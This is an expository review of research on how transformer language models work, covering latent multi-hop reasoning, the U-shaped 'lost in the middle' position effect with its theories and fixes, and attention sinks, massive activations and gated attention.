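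A later post, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on 24 questions. Four of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on the airport of a certain capital, and each version describes the capital less directly than the one before:

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
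|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can do four or five steps and Sol two or three. The sample is small and informal, but Subramani wrote many of the questions for the test, and OpenAI's software showed no hidden reasoning tokens. Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from an architecture that passes information through the same layers more than once, which would give the model several chances to look up a fact. Outsiders can't check this without access to the model. The airport questions also rely on facts from pretraining, so they don't show whether Astra could combine two facts from separate fine-tuning documents.

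In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues used 43 benchmarks to measure how long a task models can complete without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 solves half of the tasks that take a person about three minutes, and the task length at which frontier models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the benchmarks test recall, so these figures don't measure reasoning alone.

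In a November 2026 installment of *Physics of Language Models*, most models scored near random guessing on two-step questions about birth years stated in the prompt. Only Transformers with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training reached about 50%, and even the best lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text came before the question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model often retrieves the connecting fact correctly but fails to use it in later layers.

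### Whether "reasoning" is the right word

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, says a model reasons out of context if it reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and the steps are not in its context window. Both logical deduction and inference from probabilities count. By this definition, there is a good case for calling these results reasoning. A single coin flip can't reveal a bias and a single distance can't identify Paris, so something must have combined the evidence. Astra's accuracy also falls on longer chains, as one would expect if the model carries out the steps one after another.

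The objection to calling this "reasoning" concerns how the model reaches its answer. If Wang and colleagues are right, gradient descent accounts for most of the result in the hidden-city task. Each example moves a vector slightly, and by the end of training the model treats City 50337 as Paris. When someone asks about the local food, it uses what it had already learned about Paris. Evans accepts that some of the reasoning in such cases may happen during training, but by that standard, fitting a line to measurements would also be reasoning.

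A less convincing objection is that the process can't be reasoning because it ignores whether a conclusion makes sense, linking countries to programming languages as readily as cities to their languages. The invented links in Huang and colleagues' training data had no exceptions, and extending such a pattern to a new case is ordinary induction, which can also mislead people. The word "reasoning" fits best when a model has to combine separate facts when it answers, as Astra does with the airport questions. For trained habits and hidden cities, "generalization" describes the evidence equally well and assumes less about what happens inside the model.

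## Position effects in long contexts

Models often fail to combine facts from separate training documents, so developers commonly put the facts in the prompt instead. Even then, how well a model uses a fact can depend on where it appears in the prompt. A difference caused only by position is called a position effect. The best-known example is a U-shaped curve, in which accuracy is high for information at the beginning or end of a long prompt and lower for information in the middle.

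### The U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, measured the effect with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, followed by the question. Only one passage held the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. The team then moved the answer passage to different places in the list. With 20 passages, accuracy was as follows:

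| Model | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the passage containing the answer moved from first to tenth place, the largest drop of the four models. It then did worse than with no passages. Claude 1.3 and MPT varied by less than 5 points, and LongChat's accuracy hardly recovered when that passage came last.

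Another test used pairs of random identifiers instead of ordinary language. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs, and the model was given one identifier (the "key") and had to return its partner (the "value"). Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% at its worst position among 300 pairs. The same model scored 100% when the key appeared before the list as well as after it. Because of the causal mask, the model can use the key while processing the pairs only if the key comes before them. Repeating the question in this way made little difference with the Wikipedia passages.

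The curve remained when Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages and told the model that the order was random, and when they replaced those passages with unrelated ones. MPT-30B showed it before and after instruction training. The curve did depend on model size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 favored only the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions favored both ends. Flan-UL2 reads its input in both directions before answering, and its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those in its training. On longer inputs, it also favored the ends.

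Psychologists have long known that people show a similar curve, remembering the first and last items of a list best. They call these advantages primacy and recency, and AI researchers have adopted the terms.

Not every model does better at both the start and the end of its context. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran the identifier test with 140 pairs on other open models. A chat version of MPT-30B scored 71.4% at the start, 31.6% in the middle and 74.0% at the end, a clear U-shaped curve. Vicuna 7B scored 98.4% at the start and below 1% at every later position they tested. A theory of position effects has to explain both why the U-shaped curve is common and why the shape varies so much between models.

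### Why early tokens have more influence

The causal mask lets information from the first token reach the final position directly or through any of the tokens in between, whereas a late token has few such routes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea as a theorem in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* by treating the mask as a network of one-way links and tracing how information moves through it from layer to layer.

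Let $P^{(t)}(j)$ be the share of a position's final content that comes from input token $j$ after $t$ layers. In a Transformer with attention but no residual stream or position encodings, and with suitably bounded weights, Wu and colleagues proved that

$$P^{(t)}(1) \to 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P^{(t)}(j) \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\epsilon\bigr)^t \quad \text{for } j > 1$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. With enough layers, everything comes from the first token, whatever the text is about. The result depends on softmax, which never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero and so never closes a route completely. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the process but does not stop it.

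Trained models, however, still use late tokens, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem. Two later papers trace it to the residual stream, which lets a position's vector bypass attention.

### Counting paths through three layers

An example with five tokens and three layers shows how the mask and the residual stream work together. Each position divides its attention equally among the tokens the mask allows. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) makes this assumption for untrained networks, whose random queries and keys do not yet favor any token. Position 5 gives each token a weight of 1/5, position 2 gives 1/2 to each of the first two, and position 1 gives itself a weight of 1.

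At each layer, information can stay where it is or move to a later position. The number of paths from token $j$ to the last of $L$ positions in $H$ layers is

$$\binom{L - j + H - 1}{H - 1}$$

In the example, this gives 15 paths from token 1, 6 from token 3 and only one from token 5. The weight of each path is the product of the attention weights along it. On its single path, token 5 attends to itself three times, for a weight of $1/5 \times 1/5 \times 1/5$, or 0.8%. One of token 1's paths stays in place for two layers and then jumps to position 5, for a weight of $1 \times 1 \times 1/5$, or 20%. Token 1's 15 paths add up to 67%.

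Now suppose that each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention. Token 5 gains a path that skips attention in all three layers, with a weight of $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2$, or 12.5%. The shares of influence on the last position become:

| Token | Paths through attention | Share, attention only | Share with the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 67% | 33% |
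| 2 | 10 | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 1% | 22% |

The last column is a lopsided U. Its low point is at token 4, right beside the last token, rather than in the middle, because the direct path helps only the last token. This is a problem if the theory is meant to explain accuracy. Liu and colleagues' prompts ended with the question, which came after the final passage. Equal attention would give that passage no advantage, so something else must extend the benefit to earlier tokens.

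### Position encodings and positional hidden states

Position encodings can do this. ALiBi, for example, lowers the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ by $m(i-j)$, where $m$ is a fixed slope, so every layer favors recent tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined this with the other two influences. They described layer $t$ by the matrix

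$$R^{(t)} = (1 - \lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token in place. The matrix $A^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights, and $\lambda_t$ is the share the layer takes from attention, which is always one half in the five-token example. They proved that, under a mild condition on the attention weights, each additional layer shifts influence toward earlier tokens, while a smaller $\lambda_t$ or an encoding that favors recent tokens shifts it toward later ones.

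The size of $\lambda_t$ matters greatly in a deep network. With 36 layers and a constant share of one half, the last token's direct path would have a weight of $1/2^{36}$, and almost all the influence would again come from the start. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore measured $\lambda_t$ in each layer of ten pretrained models. They compared each token's predicted influence with its measured influence, which is how strongly a small change to its embedding alters the predicted next token. On a scale where 1 is the length of the prompt, the average distance between the predicted and measured influence profiles was 0.62 without a residual stream, 0.60 with a constant share of one half, and 0.09 with the measured shares. For the ALiBi models, the prediction used no information about the content of the text.

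Herasimchyk and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence about influence, but most of the tests used inputs of only 256 tokens, and they leave the link from influence to accuracy for later work.

Yu and colleagues came closer to that link by changing the mask and measuring accuracy. The mask also gives a model information about a token's position, because a token that can attend to many others ends up with a different vector from one that can attend to few. They tested whether this information matters using Mistral 7B and a list of 50 identifier pairs. In layers 2 to 8 only, they changed the mask so that the tokens of the correct pair could not attend to anything before that pair, as if it were first in the list. They then looked at layers 15 to 20,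 where the model's attention settles on the correct pair.

Attention to the pair rose at every position, and so did accuracy. In the middle, attention almost reached the level normally found at the beginning. The later layers still had their normal mask and position encodings, so the vectors must have carried the effect. Giving the correct pair the last pair's position numbers helped less, and giving it the first pair's position numbers made results worse near the end.

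Part of this may have a simpler explanation. A pair that can't attend to its neighbors also can't pick up information from them, which may have kept its vectors cleaner and made it easier for the model to find. Another test makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Some individual entries of the vectors, when averaged over 2,000 random strings, rise or fall steadily with position, and Yu and colleagues call these entries positional hidden states. When they lowered one such entry for a single pair, attention to that pair increased greatly, even though the pair could still attend to its neighbors.

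### Whether the shape is inevitable

Chowdhury makes the boldest claim for architecture, calling the effect a "structural inevitability" of deep Transformers that generate text from left to right. For long inputs and equal attention, the paths in the example lead to a simple formula. If $x$ is a token's place in the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence after $H$ layers of attention is

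$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!} \left( \ln \frac{1}{x} \right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, every token has the same influence. With three layers, influence is 10.6 at $x = 0.01$, 1% of the way through the context, and only 0.24 halfway through. The residual stream adds a spike in influence at the last token.

To test this, Chowdhury measured influence in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. The ranking of positions had a 0.99 correlation with the theory's prediction, and removing RoPE, the model's position encoding, made almost no difference. So a U shape exists before the model has learned anything, and it remains after training. The most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential ones in the untrained network and about 1,000 times in the pretrained one. Training had also spread the spike at the end over the last 10–15% of the tokens, which could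 give the final passages the advantage that the simple theory does not predict.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the curve to the tasks a model is trained on. They borrowed two tasks from research on human memory and trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama from scratch on lists of 64 words. In free recall, the model has to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In running span, it has to repeat only the last one to seven words.

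Models trained on free recall repeated nearly the whole list correctly and usually began with its first words. Those trained on running span recalled the end of the list best. When Salvatore and colleagues trained the GPT-2 models on both tasks at once, accuracy was U-shaped, higher at the beginning and end of the list than in the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now began its recall from either end of the list. The same pattern appeared in a task closer to ordinary pretraining, in which the models filled gaps in a sequence of symbols.

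Architecture still affected the results. On free recall, an older recurrent network, which also works from left to right, favored early words, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, showed no position preference. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers in which the first token attracts most of the attention, the advantage of early words disappeared, but running span barely changed.

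Huan and Yuan's purely mathematical paper, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026), limits what can be concluded from the architecture. They studied a model in which depth and position are continuous and the weights can take any values within certain bounds. In this model, the mask can strengthen early positions and the residual stream can preserve an advantage at the end, but neither alone forces a U shape. They also give conditions that are sufficient, but not necessary, for both ends to have an advantage over the middle.

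Suppose that in the five-token example, training leads positions 3, 4 and 5 to put nearly all their attention on token 3. The mask and the residual stream are unchanged, but the tokens' contributions no longer form a U, because token 3 now supplies about 87% of the final vector and token 5 supplies most of the rest.

The three results are compatible because they concern different things. Chowdhury's formula describes the influence of tokens in networks with random weights, Huan and Yuan allow for trained weights, and Salvatore and colleagues measured accuracy after training. Chowdhury also says that training might overcome the effect and that influence is not a direct measure of retrieval accuracy. The dispute is over whether the influence profile a network starts with causes the trained model's errors, or whether the training data would produce them in any network.

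### The missing experiment

To settle this, researchers would need to vary the architecture and the training demands independently. Salvatore and colleagues covered three of the four combinations:

| | Every position matters equally | Recent positions matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right model | High accuracy throughout, recall starts at the beginning | U-shaped accuracy in GPT-2 |
| Model that reads in both directions | No preference | Not tested |

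In the first row, the same GPT-2 architecture had a weak middle under one set of demands but not the other, which counts against a purely architectural account. A purely data-based account fits poorly with the first column, where only the left-to-right models favored the start. The most informative result would be the one for the empty cell, a model like T5 trained on both tasks. If it also developed a U, the demands alone would be enough to produce one. If it favored only the end, the advantage at the start would depend on left-to-right processing.

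Flan-UL2 is suggestive because it read in both directions, learned from ordinary text and hardly varied with position. But it differs from GPT-3.5-Turbo in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause. A proper test would also need inputs much longer than 64 words. It would have to track both influence and retrieval accuracy in the same models from the first training step, since of these two, Chowdhury measured only influence and Salvatore and colleagues measured only accuracy.

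The different results for the three sizes of Llama 2 don't settle the matter either. Larger models usually have more layers, so the theory of Wu and colleagues also predicts that they would favor the start more strongly.

Another approach is to train an existing model further. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the loss in the middle to training that never teaches a model that any position can matter. It describes FILM-7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained on questions about contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more short segments that could be anywhere in the context. FILM-7B largely overcame the loss. *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) reports similar success with training that ignores position, and also reports that some Chinese models did badly at the end of the prompt as well as in the middle. The dip is therefore not a fixed limit,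 but these results don't show that data caused it, since the right training could also overcome a tendency that comes from the architecture.

### Correcting the attention weights

Developers can also correct position effects without retraining. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) began with cases in which Vicuna 7B answered wrongly even though it had been given the right passage, placed tenth of 20. The model's attention was highest for the passages at the beginning and end, even after the team shuffled the order. In 74% of these cases, the passage most similar to the wrong answer was in the half of the passages that received more attention.

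The team assumed that the attention to a passage $d$ in place $k$ is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Attn}(d, k) = \text{rel}(d) + \text{bias}(k)$$

The first part depends on how relevant the passage is and the second only on its place. Putting the same meaningless dummy passage in each place reveals the second part. Subtraction then removes it:

$$\text{rel}(d) - \text{rel}(\text{dummy}) = \text{Attn}(d, k) - \text{Attn}(\text{dummy}, k)$$

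For instance, if a passage in the middle receives 0.05 and the dummy receives 0.02 in the same position, the passage's corrected score is 0.03. A passage at the start that receives 0.08, where the dummy receives 0.07, has a corrected score of 0.01 and ranks below the middle passage.

When the passage containing the answer was in the middle of 20 passages, the original attention weights ranked it among the top three 20.5% of the time, not far above the 15% expected by chance. Weights corrected for position did so 68.3% of the time. The original weights therefore contained information about which passage was relevant, but the model's preference for certain positions obscured it.

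Hsieh and colleagues then redistributed attention according to the corrected scores while the model answered. On two question sets and two models, accuracy for answers in the middle rose by 6 to 15 points, and results improved in 22 of 24 comparisons. The correction takes a lot of computation because it needs additional runs of the model for every place in the list. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not explain where the preference comes from.

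Yu and colleagues targeted an earlier cause, the positional hidden states. Their method searches for an entry that changes smoothly with position and multiplies it by a factor below 1. To limit side effects, it applies the change only to the last token's attention in the middle layers. The largest average gains were 9.3 points on the question task and 15.2 points on the identifier task, where MPT-30B rose from 50.7% to 65.9% but still did worst in the middle of the context.

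In Vicuna 7B, setting the factor above 1 moved attention toward the start of the context, negative values moved it toward the end, and accuracy was highest between 0.5 and −1. This graded response is good evidence that the entry is one of the causes. But the method is not reliable for every model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 71.0% to 53.9% on the identifier task, and other models lost accuracy at the start. Average scores hardly changed on LongBench, a collection of 16 more realistic tasks, and Yu and colleagues suggest that position matters less in these tasks.

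### Position and length in newer models

Models may also do worse on long prompts simply because there is more to read. To separate this from a position effect, researchers have to vary length and position independently. The first experiments by Liu and colleagues already allow this comparison. These are the results for the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with the longer context window:

| Passages in the prompt | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
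|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

With the answer passage alone, the model scored 88.6%. Adding nine other passages lowered the score by at least 11.7 points wherever the answer passage was placed, so some of the loss didn't depend on position. Going from 10 passages to 30 lowered the score by a further 3.5 points when the answer passage was at the start and 10 points when it was in the middle, but made no difference when it was at the end. An average over all positions would have hidden that, in this model, the additional length mostly hurt the middle.

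Later tests with longer prompts often found a different pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with facts near the end of the input. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start, although some, such as Llama 3, still tended to do better with facts near the start.

By 2025, simple retrieval had become easy for many models. Yu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 was already close to perfect on such tasks, which left little for their correction to improve. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested Claude on structured facts, each identified by a drug, its target and a laboratory test, and found no drop in accuracy in the middle of the context, even when the facts filled 97.5% of the window. The paper suggests that facts with unique identifiers are much easier to find than a relevant passage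 among similar ones. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues supports this. In 2023, they found that Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect on identifiers but made many mistakes with passages.

*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) compared four models from 2025, varying the position of the facts and the length of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found stated facts almost perfectly at every position, and longer prompts did not worsen their results. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy still followed a pronounced U-shaped curve. When it had to draw a conclusion from the facts, its accuracy fell to nearly 50% for facts in the middle of the prompt and recovered toward the end. When the prompt warned against making things up, GPT-5 mini began to fail on facts in the middle and later parts, but only once the text filled more than 60% of the context window.

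The effect thus no longer applies to language models in general, at least for looking up a stated fact. It persists in some models, especially when the task requires inference, and its size in one model is a poor guide to its size in another. Other position effects don't fit the U-shaped curve. *The Position Curse* (2026) describes models that struggle to locate the last few items of a list, where the curve predicts good results. In November 2026, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* proposed another correction that needs no training, which changes how the model encodes positions while it runs.

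## Attention sinks on the first token

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of a model's attention whatever its meaning. The causal mask also gives early tokens an advantage, but that is a separate effect; in a sink, the attention weights themselves are higher for the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks even in small models and showed that they develop during pretraining. Researchers had described similar patterns since 2019 under names such as "null attention", and the current name comes from an attempt to reduce memory use.

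### Dropping the first tokens

While a model writes, the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. An obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this works until the very first tokens drop out of the cache, and then the model collapses. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a book of 65,000 tokens:

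| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first words with four line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but it hardly mattered what they were. Removing the first tokens raised MPT 7B's perplexity from 15 to 460, but Falcon 7B's only from 12 to 18.

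Keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones let several families of models run stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22 times faster than recomputing the recent window for each new token. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 3.6% when it kept only recent tokens and 71.3% when it also kept the first four. The model still loses everything between the first four tokens and the recent ones, so the method does not extend its memory.

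### A head with nothing to read

Xiao and colleagues traced the sink to softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one. Suppose an attention head looks for apostrophes, and the current position can see the first token and three ordinary words. Without a sink, all four might score 0. The head would then give each a weight of 0.25 and add an average of irrelevant values to the residual stream. Now suppose training has raised the first token's score to 4, and that a matching word scores 8:

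| Situation | First token | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sink, no match | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Sink, no match | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Sink, word 4 matches | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.981 |
| First token dropped, no match | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

If the first token's value vector is short, the head in the second row adds almost nothing, which is correct when there is no apostrophe. The sink barely interferes when an apostrophe is present. Dropping the first token from the cache makes the weight on each irrelevant word about 19 times larger, and this happens in many heads at once. The first token is the natural sink because every later position can attend to it.

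In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a very similar head in Gemma 7B. It responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, a special token that opens the text. In their example, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that a softmax Transformer has to form a sink for tasks of this kind, where the model must act only on a trigger.

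If softmax is responsible, sinks should disappear when the weights no longer have to sum to one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight independently, and no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested the other half of the explanation, that sinks form because many positions have nothing useful to attend to. They trained tiny models to find a value hidden in partly random filler. The models gave the first token 31.6% of their attention when they also had to predict every next token, but only 4.9% when just the answer counted toward the loss. Evenly spread attention would give it 4.4% in these 96-token texts. The models found the value about equally often in both cases, though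 not much more often than if they had picked any value in the text. The sigmoid models learned to predict ordinary text without forming a sink, so Rizwan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the training objective produces the sink and the architecture doesn't. Sinks seem to require both softmax and many positions that must produce an output.

### Massive activations

A head that attends to the first token regardless of its content needs some way to recognize it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a likely marker. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a typical activation in the middle layers is about 0.2 in size, but up to four are far larger, and the largest exceeds 2,000. These large activations always occur in the same two entries of the hidden-state vector, and only at the first token and at the first period or line break.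 They appear suddenly in the second layer and stay almost constant until layer 30.

When the team set these four numbers to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing four ordinary activations instead did no harm. Accuracy also held at 68.9% when the team set the original four to their average over many texts. The model therefore depends on these numbers, although they contain almost no information about the text.

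*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how they lead to a sink:

1. A few early feedforward blocks strongly amplify one particular direction, and a token whose vector lines up with it gets the huge values.
2. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers, because each layer only adds to it.
3. Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. Next to entries in the thousands, all the others shrink to almost nothing, so the vector looks nearly the same in every text.
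4. The token's key is then nearly constant too, and many heads learn queries that match it.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues traced the start of this sequence to one entry in the input to an early feedforward block. It is always the same entry in a given model, and its value determines whether the massive activations appear.

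Sun and colleagues concluded that the sink works as a bias. Its value vector barely changes from text to text, so attending to it adds nearly the same vector whatever the input. To test this, they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, which gave the model a constant to attend to. It performed as well as a normal GPT-2 and had no massive activations.

### A guard against too much mixing

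Barbero and colleagues argue that a sink helps a model by limiting how much attention mixes information between tokens. After many layers of mixing, the tokens' vectors become hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink mixes very little. If the sink gets 90% of the weight, each of the other tokens gets about a tenth of what it would have had. A change in one word that must pass through two such attention steps to reach another position then arrives with roughly a hundredth of the strength it would have had.

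Researchers changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how much the other tokens' vectors changed. They changed much more when the prompt had no start marker. But Gemma was trained with the marker, so removing it may disturb the model in other ways. The researchers also trained small models with the marker always first. When they then left it out, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first.

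The theory predicts stronger sinks in models that are larger or trained on longer texts, since both increase mixing. In models with 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and common after training on longer ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the start marker more than 80% of their attention, compared with 73% at 70 billion parameters and 78% at 405 billion.

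These results fit the theory, but they don't favor it over the simpler explanation that a head attends to the first token when it finds no relevant tokens elsewhere. A longer text contains more irrelevant tokens, and a model with 16,128 heads probably has more specialized heads that are idle most of the time.

### The circuit in GPT-2

The most complete account of how one model builds its sink comes from Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to indicate its position. It also adds a fixed vector $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query in a head. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ therefore includes the term

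$$b_Q \cdot k_j$$

which doesn't depend on $i$ at all. If this term is large for the first token, every position will attend to it.

It is large because of the first layer's feedforward network, which turns the position vector for place 1 into massive activations in three entries. The matrix that computes the keys turns these entries into a key that lines up with $b_Q$. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing the smallest GPT-2 while it processed 300 texts:

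| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first word but keep its position vector | 56.1% |
| Give the first token the position vector for place 2 | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of places 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Disconnect the three large entries from the keys | 36.7% |
| Disconnect three random entries from the keys | 56.3% |

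This is strong causal evidence because the controls show that the sink depends on every part of the proposed circuit, but not on the word itself or on random entries. Some of the sink remains when the query bias or the three entries are removed, so other components must contribute.

But the circuit can't explain sinks in general, because many models have no query bias, and researchers have found sinks in Transformers without feedforward networks and in others without position encodings. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) argues that RoPE, the most common position encoding, isn't responsible either. Sinks seem to form during training from whatever components are available, which suggests that they are useful, though Ran-Milo and colleagues don't claim to know what for.

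Most of these accounts are compatible. Softmax creates the need for a sink, massive activations mark the token that serves as one, and GPT-2's circuit is one way of producing the mark. The main disagreement is over what a head receives from the sink. Barbero and colleagues argue that it receives almost nothing and that this is the sink's purpose, while Sun and colleagues argue that it receives a useful constant.

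In an early experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained one small model with an extra token whose key and value were all zeros and another with a learnable extra token. When the cache held only the extra token and recent text, perplexity was 18.0 with the learned token and 19.9 with the zero token. The model with the zero token still relied partly on the first real tokens. This slightly favors the constant, but the learned token's key was also adjustable, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the value.

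### Moving the sink and removing it

A learned sink token gives spare attention a harmless place to go, but the attention still collects in a sink, and the learned token doesn't always fully replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of a learnable sink like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The learnable sink absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, while others kept using the first token, and the developers left it out of their final design.

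Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, removed the need for a sink by giving each head a way to stay silent. After the head has computed its output $Y$, a gate multiplies every entry by a number between 0 and 1:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $X$ is the vector at the current position, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. When the gate is near 0, it doesn't matter where the head's attention went. The team compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters:

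| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head, set by the current token | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values, set by the token being read | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| The same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
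| Unable to go below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row is the best evidence for the softmax account. Its gate has the same form as the successful one but can't close, and the sink stayed almost as strong as before. The gate on the values cut the largest activations by nearly 90% but left a substantial sink, so a model can have a sink without massive activations, or at least with much smaller ones.

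The gate also improved scores on standard tests, raising the result on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. But most of the improvement in perplexity doesn't seem to come from removing the sink. A gate shared by all heads achieved about 85% of that improvement while 30% of the attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues credit part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute functions that two successive matrix multiplications can't.

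The gate also made training more stable, a benefit more closely connected to the sink and its activations. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model failed to train without the gate but trained well with it. The team suggests that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in the low-precision numbers used for training.

The other benefit appeared when Qiu and colleagues extended models trained on 32,000 tokens to handle 128,000. Before the extension, the gated model scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-context skills, and the other model scored 79.5%. After the extension, the gated model scored 72.9% at 32,000 tokens and 58.8% at 128,000, while the other scored 37.9% and 31.7%. They hypothesize that the gap widened because the learned sink depends on position settings that the extension changes. The near-equal scores before the extension suggest that a sink does little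 harm within the length a model was trained on.

Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their tiny models, where the gate lowered attention to the first token only from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop well within the variation between runs. Their gates had an average value of 0.69 after a short training run, so they had not learned to close.

A closed gate limits mixing, as a sink does, so gated models are compatible with the theory that sinks serve to limit mixing, provided that heads need only some way to do nothing and not a sink in particular. Repeating the "greatest" and "best" experiment on a gated model would be a good test. If limited mixing is what matters, the change should spread no further than in a normal model with its sink intact.

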